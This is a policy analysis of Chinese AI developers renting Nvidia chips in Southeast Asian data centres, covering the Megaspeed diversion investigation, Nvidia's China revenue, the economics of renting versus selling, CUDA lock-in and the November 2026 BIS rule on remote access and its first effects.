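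Rental therefore seems to have supplemented Chinese chips more than it replaced them. Chinese chipmakers could hardly have supplied the same computing power. Huawei's expected output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is smaller than Zakaria's median estimate for rented chips, and Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told *The Information* that Chinese chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and took months to arrive. Without rental, some developers would probably have trained smaller models and others bought more smuggled chips, as Moonshot reportedly did.

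Renting US chips abroad may have reduced the effort that Chinese developers put into training on Chinese chips. If Alibaba and ByteDance had been unable to train abroad, their engineers would have had more reason to help Huawei fix its software. Any such effect would not appear in chip sales for years, and it cannot be measured from the documented deals.

### Who the landlords were

Heim wanted the US to rent out the chips itself. But Indosat and Datasection bought their chips, and Aolani was to do the same. These foreign companies would then rent the chips out. The US kept some influence because the operators will want more American chips, but it no longer owned or ran the ones Chinese companies were using.

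The Oracle cluster in Johor is closer to what advocates of renting had in mind because an American company is involved, although the chips are in Malaysia. There is also some evidence that Chinese customers have used the largest American clouds. Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an Amazon account that gave it access to Nvidia A100s and H100s, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model, considered spending slightly less but did not go ahead. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the university's money would have rented about one H100 for a year.

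The amounts in these cases are tiny, but the cases may not be representative. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would answer.

The US government's powers also depended on the operator's nationality. According to Tan, BIS could have attached conditions on remote access when it licensed chip exports to foreign data centres, but it had generally not done so. It had fewer powers over American companies' data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export.

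### Customer checks and intermediaries

Advocates of renting expected providers to find out who their customers were and turn some away. Before November 2026, no general rule required this. The Biden administration proposed a rule on identifying foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but did not put it into force. Tan also doubts that BIS could do much checking itself, because the Government Accountability Office has found that BIS struggles even to enforce the controls on physical chips.

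Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners in the INF Tech deal before they received the chips. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, went through the same process. But INF Tech and Fudan University were not on the Entity List, so they would have passed a check against it, as would most Chinese companies.

Tencent is a harder test of RAND's argument that a provider could screen customers for links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon has put Tencent on its list of alleged Chinese military companies, yet Tencent reportedly got the chips through an intermediary, under a contract that kept its name confidential. Shenzhen University also got access to Amazon's chips through an intermediary. Datasection presumably knew who its customer was, so the main problem was that no rule required it to act.

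Aivres, which sold the racks for INF Tech, was also to supply Aolani's servers. It supplied Megaspeed too, the cloud company at the centre of the most serious allegations. Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, according to PC Gamer. Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips because it is an American company.

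### Megaspeed

A cloud company has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of AI chips and keep them near China, which makes it a useful cover for smuggling. American officials suspect that Singapore-based Megaspeed served as such a cover, but they have not publicly established this.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It obtained up to $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips through Aivres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Officials told the *New York Times* that Megaspeed had sent systems to data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia, where Chinese customers might have used them remotely or someone might have shipped them on to China. At the time, US rules generally allowed companies to rent the chips to Chinese firms but prohibited re-exporting them to China without a licence.

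The most specific sign of smuggling is Bloomberg reporting that, according to Epoch AI, suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. The *Financial Times* has described smuggling routes through several Southeast Asian countries and sales on the Chinese black market. But nobody outside the investigation knows how many chips, if any, reached China or exactly how, as ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) explains. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows the law.

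The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and asked Commerce to pause its own inquiry, which it did. The statement refers only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". As of 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

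On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so later. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place.

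If Megaspeed did divert the chips, its case shows that keeping rented chips in the operator's building controls them only if the operator is honest or someone counts the chips. Counting them is easier abroad than in China, where inspections need Beijing's permission, but it can still require several governments to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that chips had been routed through Singapore to other countries and that Singapore could not investigate everything that happened there.

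### Cutting off access

No provider in the documented rentals cut off a Chinese customer over how it used the chips. Megaspeed lost its supply, but slowly, and it was an operator rather than a customer renting chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it the year after the investigation began, and BIS took another 17 months to blacklist it. Neither step would have recovered the chips Megaspeed already had. Bain Capital's data centre business has also removed Megaspeed as a tenant. This takes away a building and its electricity, but a tenant that owns its servers can move them elsewhere.

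Long contracts are another weakness. RAND saw each renewal as a chance to negotiate, but according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Renewals therefore come less often than chip purchases, which RAND expected every three or four years. A government can still intervene before a contract ends, but it has to force the operator to break the agreement. That operator may be a company in an allied country that depends on one customer. Datasection, for example, expected its existing customer to provide about half of its sales in the year to March 2027.

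### What American agencies can learn

It is much harder to judge whether rental has helped American intelligence, because any successes would be secret. Tan calls the value of such information "an open question". American agencies have the clearest legal route to information held by American cloud companies, but most of the documented large deals were with foreign companies.

Kratsios's statement about Moonshot shows that the US government believed it knew which chips a Chinese developer had used in Thailand. He did not say how it found out. The information could have come from an operator, a supplier or an intelligence source unconnected to the rental. He also said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell servers, so the government evidently also learned about chips that Moonshot did not rent.

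The government also seems to have known little about rentals in general. By the time Kimi K3 appeared, the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Chinese firms were getting access to Blackwells and other advanced chips, months after newspapers had described several such deals. King knows of no cloud provider that tells the government how much computing power its Chinese customers use. Zakaria hoped that the government had a secret estimate better than his own.

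## Who earns what when chips are sold, rented or withheld

The case for supplying China with American computing power rests partly on revenue and influence. Supplying China currently adds little revenue, because Nvidia can sell almost everything it makes to other customers. Renting chips can earn more than selling them, but most of the extra income goes to the data centre's owner, which in the best-documented rentals was a foreign company.

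### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's financial years end in late January. The annual figures below come from its accounts, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the half-year figures come from the quarterly report it filed in August (Nvidia, 2026).

| Period | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
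| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

The Chinese share fell mostly because sales elsewhere grew so fast. Revenue from Chinese customers was still higher in the year to January 2026 than two years earlier.

These figures overstate Nvidia's AI chip sales in China. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia received $7.9 billion in revenue from Chinese customers, but shipments to China of the H200 and related chips made up less than 1 percent of data centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia can also sell gaming and workstation cards in China, but the division that sells them had only $7.2 billion in revenue worldwide. Chinese customers would have had to buy nearly everything that division sold to account for the rest. Some of the revenue probably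 came from networking equipment, or from Chinese-headquartered companies buying for users in other countries.

Nvidia's revenue figures for Singapore are even harder to interpret, because the company used to report revenue by where it sent the bill. Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, compared with $17.1 billion for China, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. The Singapore figure rose to $33.2 billion in the 12 months to July 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026). Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there. The figure is therefore a poor guide to chip rental or smuggling in Southeast Asia.

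Nvidia stopped listing Singapore in its accounts in late 2025, when it began reporting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing address. China's total for the year to January 2025 is $7.9 billion higher under the new method, so Nvidia must have billed Chinese companies for at least that much outside China.

### What the bans cost Nvidia

When Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. That was about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion in sales in the next one.

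Nvidia's charge for unwanted H200s in the first half of 2026 was only $0.4 billion. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so few other customers wanted it, whereas the H200 was an ordinary product. A sudden ban is therefore especially expensive when a chip is made for one market. Nvidia argues that investing in new chips is riskier because the rules may change before a product is ready.

In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that China's market for AI chips would grow to almost $50 billion. Nvidia wanted looser rules, and its forecast is weak evidence of what Beijing would have let Chinese companies buy. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia said it could not offer a competitive data centre chip that both Washington and Beijing would approve for wide distribution.

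Even $50 billion would be small compared with Nvidia's other sales. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, assuming it sells no data centre processors to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). That would bring the year's total to about $424 billion. Revenue rose by $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters, almost as much as Chinese customers spent in the whole year to January 2026. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70 to about 75 percent (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

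### Would someone else buy the chips?

When chips are scarce, a ban on sales to China mostly changes who gets them. Nvidia said in August that it faced supply constraints. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October.

Rental prices also suggest a shortage. On Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress said that rents were rising for every generation of its chips and that cloud companies were using all their Nvidia capacity, according to the translation in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). The B300's rental price had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. Some customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price.

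But Nvidia is also spending heavily to help its other customers keep buying. Many lack land, electricity or credit. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with an Ohio data centre campus that OpenAI will lease. Tencent and Alibaba are large and profitable, so they would probably need less help. If money or electricity becomes the main constraint instead of chips, sales to China would add more to Nvidia's revenue because they would displace fewer sales elsewhere.

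Despite losing sales in China, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64 percent more than a year earlier. A company with slower growth or a more specialised product might have had to cut research.

### Other American suppliers

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors looked at a much wider group of companies. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. They measured the effect on share prices with an event study, which compares each share's movement with what the rest of the market would predict:

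Abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Around the announcements, the suppliers' shares returned on average about 2.5 percentage points less than the market's movements predicted. This shortfall amounted to a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. They were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. Crosignani and colleagues found no evidence that the suppliers made up for this by finding new partners in the United States or friendly countries.

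That last result differs most from Nvidia's recent experience. An ordinary component supplier can't count on having other buyers waiting, so its losses may be a better guide to what would happen to Nvidia if the AI boom ended. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have been reacting partly to the prospect of further restrictions or Chinese retaliation. The study also covers export controls in general, so its estimates can't separate the effects of a ban on chips from those of a ban on chipmaking equipment, or show what a ban on rental would cost.

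### One server, sold or rented

The deals with INF Tech and ByteDance give a rough idea of what Blackwell hardware costs. INF Tech's 2,304 chips came in racks worth about $100 million, or about $43,000 per chip. The cluster Aolani plans for ByteDance would cost about $69,000 per chip. At those prices, eight chips and the equipment around them would cost between $350,000 and $560,000.

Take a server that costs $500,000. If its eight chips cost $40,000 each, Epoch AI's guess for a B300, Nvidia receives $320,000 and the rest goes to the server maker and other suppliers. A seller gets the $500,000 once. A cloud company that rents out the server for four years, or 35,040 hours, earns:

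Rental income = chips × hours × utilisation × hourly price

Suppose customers pay $4 an hour for each chip and use 80 percent of the available hours:

8 × 35,040 × 0.8 × $4 ≈ $897,000

The $4 is an assumption, since Kress gave percentage increases but no dollar prices. Datasection's contracts provide a rough check. The reported $1.2 billion works out to about $3 per chip per hour if it covered all 15,000 chips for three years, and more if it covered only some of them.

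The cloud company has to buy and run the server. If electricity, space, staff and repairs cost $200,000 over the four years, the company makes a profit of $197,000 before interest and tax.

The next table shows who would get the money if Nvidia kept 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, as it did in the July quarter, and both American companies paid tax at Nvidia's recent rate of 16.5 percent, all of it to the US government. BIS does not allow Blackwell sales to China, so the first column shows a hypothetical sale on the H200's terms, including the 25 percent tariff on the chips. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass that tariff on to customers.

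| | Sold to a Chinese company | Rented out by an American cloud company | Rented out by a foreign cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, after tax | $134,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| American cloud company, after tax | $0 | $165,000 | $0 |
| US government | $106,000 | $72,000 | $40,000 |
| **American total** | **$240,000** | **$437,000** | **$240,000** |
| Foreign cloud company, before tax | $0 | $0 | $197,000 |

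RAND's claim that renting earns the United States more than selling holds here only if the company renting out the chips is American. When a Malaysian or Japanese company buys the server and rents it to a Chinese customer, the United States earns the same total as from selling it to that customer directly. Nvidia earns more because it avoids the tariff. The US government earns more from a direct sale than from either kind of rental, so a president who wants revenue has a reason to prefer sales.

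The advantage of having an American company rent out the chips also depends on the rental price and how much the chips are used. This table shows the cloud company's profit before interest and tax at other prices and levels of use.

| Price per chip per hour | 60% used | 80% used | 95% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | −$195,000 | −$27,000 | $99,000 |
| $4 | −$27,000 | $197,000 | $365,000 |
| $6 | $309,000 | $646,000 | $898,000 |

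Borrowing reduces the profit further. If the cloud company borrowed the whole $500,000 at 8 percent and repaid it in four equal yearly instalments, it would pay about $104,000 in interest. But it would still own the server after four years, and the high prices for renewing Hopper contracts suggest that old chips can keep bringing in rent for a long time.

Nvidia is paid when it sells its chips, whatever happens to rental prices later. But it has begun to take on some of the risk of renting them out. Under agreements it introduced in 2026, certain cloud companies buy its hardware and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity they cannot rent to other customers. These promises usually last six years and totalled $36 billion in July. In return, Nvidia may get a share of what the cloud companies earn. A similar agreement with a foreign cloud company would bring some of that company's rental income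 back to the United States.

These estimates assume that the server would otherwise stand idle or never be built. If another customer would rent it at $3.80 an hour, turning away the Chinese customer costs the cloud company about $45,000 over four years instead of $197,000. If the other customer would pay the same price as the Chinese customer, the company loses nothing.

### Why the industry is divided

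American technology companies would gain and lose from different controls.

| | Selling chips to China | Renting chips to Chinese companies | Selling machines to Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | More customers | More customers, whoever owns the data centre | Stronger Chinese competitors later |
| American cloud companies | Fewer chips for themselves and stronger Chinese clouds | More customers, if they are the landlords | Little direct effect |
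| American AI developers | Stronger competitors and scarcer chips | Stronger competitors and higher rents | Stronger competitors later |
| Toolmakers | Fewer orders from Chinese fabs, if US chips replace Chinese ones | The same, probably to a smaller extent | More sales |

Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. But its customers Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025. Both needed more chips, and both compete with Chinese cloud companies abroad. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI models, has long supported tight chip controls.

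Nvidia and the American cloud companies share only some interests on chip rental. Nvidia warned investors that the Remote Access Security Act could have a "material impact" on its business. It would lose sales if foreign operators could no longer serve Chinese companies. Amazon or Microsoft could gain from a rule that barred Chinese customers from foreign data centres but not American ones, but would gain nothing from a complete ban.

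Toolmakers have more to lose from controls at present than Nvidia. China still accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2026, compared with 7 percent of Nvidia's in the first half of its financial year. In 2024 the five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China, while Nvidia's sales there were $25 billion. Restricting machine sales while renting out chips would therefore cost toolmakers the larger business, and most of the gains would go to other companies.

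No large part of the industry has campaigned for combining tight controls on chipmaking machines with chip rental through American clouds, and these interests help explain why, though they don't show whose policy is right. The cloud companies would benefit most, but they can already rent out everything they have.

### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

Advocates of selling or renting chips hope to keep influence that depends heavily on CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007. CUDA includes tools for programming Nvidia's chips and many ready-made routines for common calculations, and it runs only on Nvidia's hardware.

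Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines to multiply matrices or move data between chips. On a Huawei chip, the framework has to call routines from CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. Simple programs can often be moved to Huawei chips with few changes. Moving is harder when Huawei has no fast version of a routine, when developers have written their own code to get more speed from Nvidia's chips, or when faults appear only after thousands of chips have been training together for days.

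Most of the cost of switching away from CUDA is engineers' time, so the cost matters less to a large developer. In a hypothetical case, moving a company's software takes 100 engineers a year, at $200,000 each. The $20 million total is 1 percent of the price of 100,000 chips at $20,000 each, but twice what a start-up would pay for 500. Small developers are therefore more dependent on CUDA than Alibaba or ByteDance, whose choices matter more to Huawei.

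Chinese developers have moved further toward domestic chips in inference than in training. A finished model repeats a fairly stable set of calculations, so engineers can adapt those and leave the rest of the software alone. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, but when it released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, the model already supported inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had announced the previous month that it would open the source code of its CANN software, which would let outside programmers fix and extend it.

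Renting Nvidia chips abroad keeps a Chinese company's training software on CUDA. But if the company runs the finished model on Chinese chips at home, it has to maintain software for those as well. It has then already done part of the work of leaving Nvidia, so a threat to cut off its rented chips will have less force than if it used CUDA for everything.

Nvidia also worries about losing developers outside China. In its August filing, it said that demand for open models, which anyone can download, helps it when people run them on Nvidia chips. It mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. If people mostly ran such models on competitors' hardware, Nvidia would lose sales. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, with more than 18 million developers.

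Letting Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips may help Nvidia, because models trained on them will work well on Nvidia chips everywhere, while models trained on Huawei chips might work best on Huawei's. The advantage is small for now, since few people outside China could get Huawei chips.

### Would Southeast Asia turn to Huawei?

Opponents of strict controls warn that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones. Nvidia says some foreign governments have already asked its customers to buy from competitors, though it does not name them. A customer that leaves Nvidia could also choose AMD or Google, so the United States would not necessarily lose the sale.

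In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for a national AI system with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. The same month, BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A data centre with Nvidia hardware therefore has good reason to be careful, since using even a few Huawei chips could end its access to future Nvidia chips.

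Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so it has little to export. The 36,000 B200s Aolani plans to use in a single cluster in Malaysia have about as much processing power as 178,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. That is more than half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

A ban on renting to Chinese companies would give Malaysian operators no obvious reason to install Huawei chips. Chinese customers went to Malaysia for Nvidia chips that they could not buy at home. They can use Huawei chips without leaving China, which Beijing would prefer. An operator that lost its Chinese customers would more likely look for other customers who wanted Nvidia chips.

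Local governments and telecoms companies are the more plausible buyers. Some may want a second supplier in case Washington restricts them next, and a few thousand chips would be enough for a government project. Beijing could spare that many for diplomatic reasons, even during a shortage at home. Larger exports would have to wait until Chinese factories made much more HBM, and even then Chinese customers could easily buy all the extra chips.

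## The November 2026 rule on remote access and its first effects

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring companies to have a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese firms with large amounts of computing power. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication but BIS can still revise it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

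*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose staff now have to interpret and enforce it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

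### What needs a licence

BIS applied the licence requirement to the chips rather than declaring remote access itself an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so sellers can't avoid the requirement just by not asking. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

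The rule also covers indirect access, so Tencent's reported arrangement with Datasection through an intermediary would need a licence. BIS counts the chips in linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived must then apply for a licence. Operators and chip exporters must also check who owns or controls their customers, which no general rule required before.

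BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which videos or products to show a user, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the largest of these systems, and the chips used for them can also train language models. To rely on the exception, an operator would need to know what its customer was running, but cloud providers generally say they don't monitor that.

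A separate licence requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. It applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle can therefore add chips in Johor without the country licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. But Oracle would still need a licence to supply ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP.

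BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking in the same rule. Foreign foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a Chinese designer's chip is too weak to need a licence. This makes it harder to repeat Sophgo's order of nearly three million dies from TSMC.

Data centres that already supplied Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat will worry operators that still need Nvidia chips much more than those that have all they want. It also departs from the May 2026 guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which did not require bona fide operators to stop using chips they had already installed.

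Datasection relies on one customer for about half its sales. If that customer is Tencent, Datasection will have to get a licence, reduce the service below the threshold or risk its future supply of chips.

BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial it chose for exports of chips to Chinese companies' own data centres in third countries. The administration can therefore let some Chinese firms rent large clusters, and it can choose which operators get the business.

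### How many chips the threshold allows

The threshold in number of chips is 12 million divided by a chip's TPP. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips a data centre can use for Chinese customers without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
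| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

At the prices in the INF Tech and Aolani deals, 333 B200s and the equipment around them would cost between $14 million and $23 million. That many chips is far more than a typical start-up or university needs, but far fewer than the largest Chinese developers have been renting. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is about seven times the threshold, Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells are 45 times the threshold, and Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance is 108 times the threshold.

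A cluster of H100s or B200s just under the limit can perform 750,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform the following number of operations in 90 days:

750,000 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Judging by its size and the amount of training data, DeepSeek's V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which this cluster could perform in about 130 days. (A rougher estimate from DeepSeek's chip hours, assuming 40 percent utilisation, is 4 × 10^24.) A Chinese company can therefore still train a model of that size abroad without a licence, but a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would take more than 50 years on the same cluster.

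Customers could try to avoid the threshold by renting from many unlinked data centres, but they would need about 1,350 sites, each just under the limit, to get the 1.03 million H100 equivalents that Zakaria estimates Chinese companies rent. They also couldn't combine those sites for one large training run. Inference is easier to divide, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a company can run separate copies in different places.

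### Data centres inside the United States

The licence requirement appears not to cover data centres in the United States, because it applies only when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located" in its explanation, but elsewhere in the same document it describes the restrictions as applying to overseas data centres.

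Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows, without completely overturning, BIS's old position that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

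The rule therefore still allows American companies to keep chips in the United States and rent them to Chinese companies, which is the kind of rental closest to Heim's proposal. Chinese companies may not want this if Tan is right that they prefer to rent in third countries to avoid American intelligence agencies. The rule also does not require American operators to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models on these chips.

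The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, could close this gap. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's powers, to cover remote access as well as exports. BIS could then require a licence for remote access even if the chips never moved. The Act would also make the November rule harder to challenge in court, because BIS would no longer have to base its authority over cloud services on the movement of hardware.

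Under the Act, BIS would still have to decide which rentals to restrict, so the Act alone would not end them. It was still pending on 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation they expected next.

### The first three weeks

Server companies reacted quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, the Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

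These reports give little indication of how much computing power Chinese firms have lost. A Thai company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence to buy the same server, so it could be among those waiting. Some shipments already on their way can still arrive by 21 December.

SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $4 per chip per hour, that would rent about 72,000 chips around the clock for five years, twice the number in Aolani's planned cluster. If they were all B200s, they would have the same TPP as about 164,000 H100s, or 16 percent of Zakaria's median estimate for Chinese rentals. These conversions are only a rough guide to scale, because the price and contract length are assumptions. The $12.58 billion comes from SemiAnalysis's own tracking and includes delayed projects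 that may still go ahead if BIS grants licences.

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to American chips abroad. This is the most direct evidence so far of how much renting chips helps a Chinese developer, but it is a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule. Moonshot also keeps some access under the rule, since it can apply for licences, rent smaller clusters or use data centres in the United States.

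SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Until now, the largest developers have reportedly trained abroad and run their models in China. The change would be consistent with the rule's threshold, which restricts training much more than inference. But developers would still need good chips in China, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips.

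Beijing could replace much of the lost rental capacity by letting the stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, as long as data centres had enough electricity and the buyers met BIS's conditions. Measured by TPP, those chips are equivalent to 600,000 H100s, more than half of Zakaria's estimate of the total Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing has kept most of them out to protect Chinese chipmakers.

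Smuggling is another way for Chinese firms to get US chips. SemiAnalysis, citing its own data, says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could mean between one and two million chips of that kind. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s.

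SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes partly from trade statistics. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The difference includes servers that travelled legally through other countries, because China records where a product was made while Taiwan records where it was shipped. But the average price of servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply in 2026, to between $350,000 and $450,000, which is hard to explain unless many contained AI chips. If smuggling is happening on this scale, limits on rental could increase it further, although the licence requirement for the five countries should make the chips harder to obtain there.

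### Beijing's response and the rare-earth precedent

China objected the day after Washington announced the rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries and said China would take "necessary measures". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

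That condition left room for a deal. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Xi and Trump were due to meet within days. Washington can offer concessions without repealing the rule, since BIS can approve individual licences before the February deadline.

Events in 2025 show how China might retaliate. In April, after Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earths. At the end of September, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Ten days later, China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi at the end of October, the two governments suspended the ownership rule and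 the broader rare-earth controls for a year.

China used rare earths to get the United States to suspend an export control within weeks, which makes its threat over remote access credible. But the rental rule mainly affects a small number of AI developers, whereas the ownership rule affected thousands of companies and almost every kind of controlled product. The rental rule also helps Beijing in one respect, because Beijing wants those developers to use more Chinese chips. Each time China restricts rare earths, other countries have more reason to pay for mines and magnet factories elsewhere.

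Host countries are under pressure from Washington too. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a worse status under US export controls. It can also add countries to the list of five. Malaysia has to weigh the income from data centres with Chinese customers against the risk to its other exports to the United States. Its government may prefer American companies to run those data centres because they can still get chips without a country licence, but local operators would then lose business.

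### The case for the rule and the case against it

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, which covered chips that Chinese companies bought abroad but not the ones they rented. It argues that rented chips can train models for the same purposes as purchased ones, such as weapons development, espionage and disinformation.

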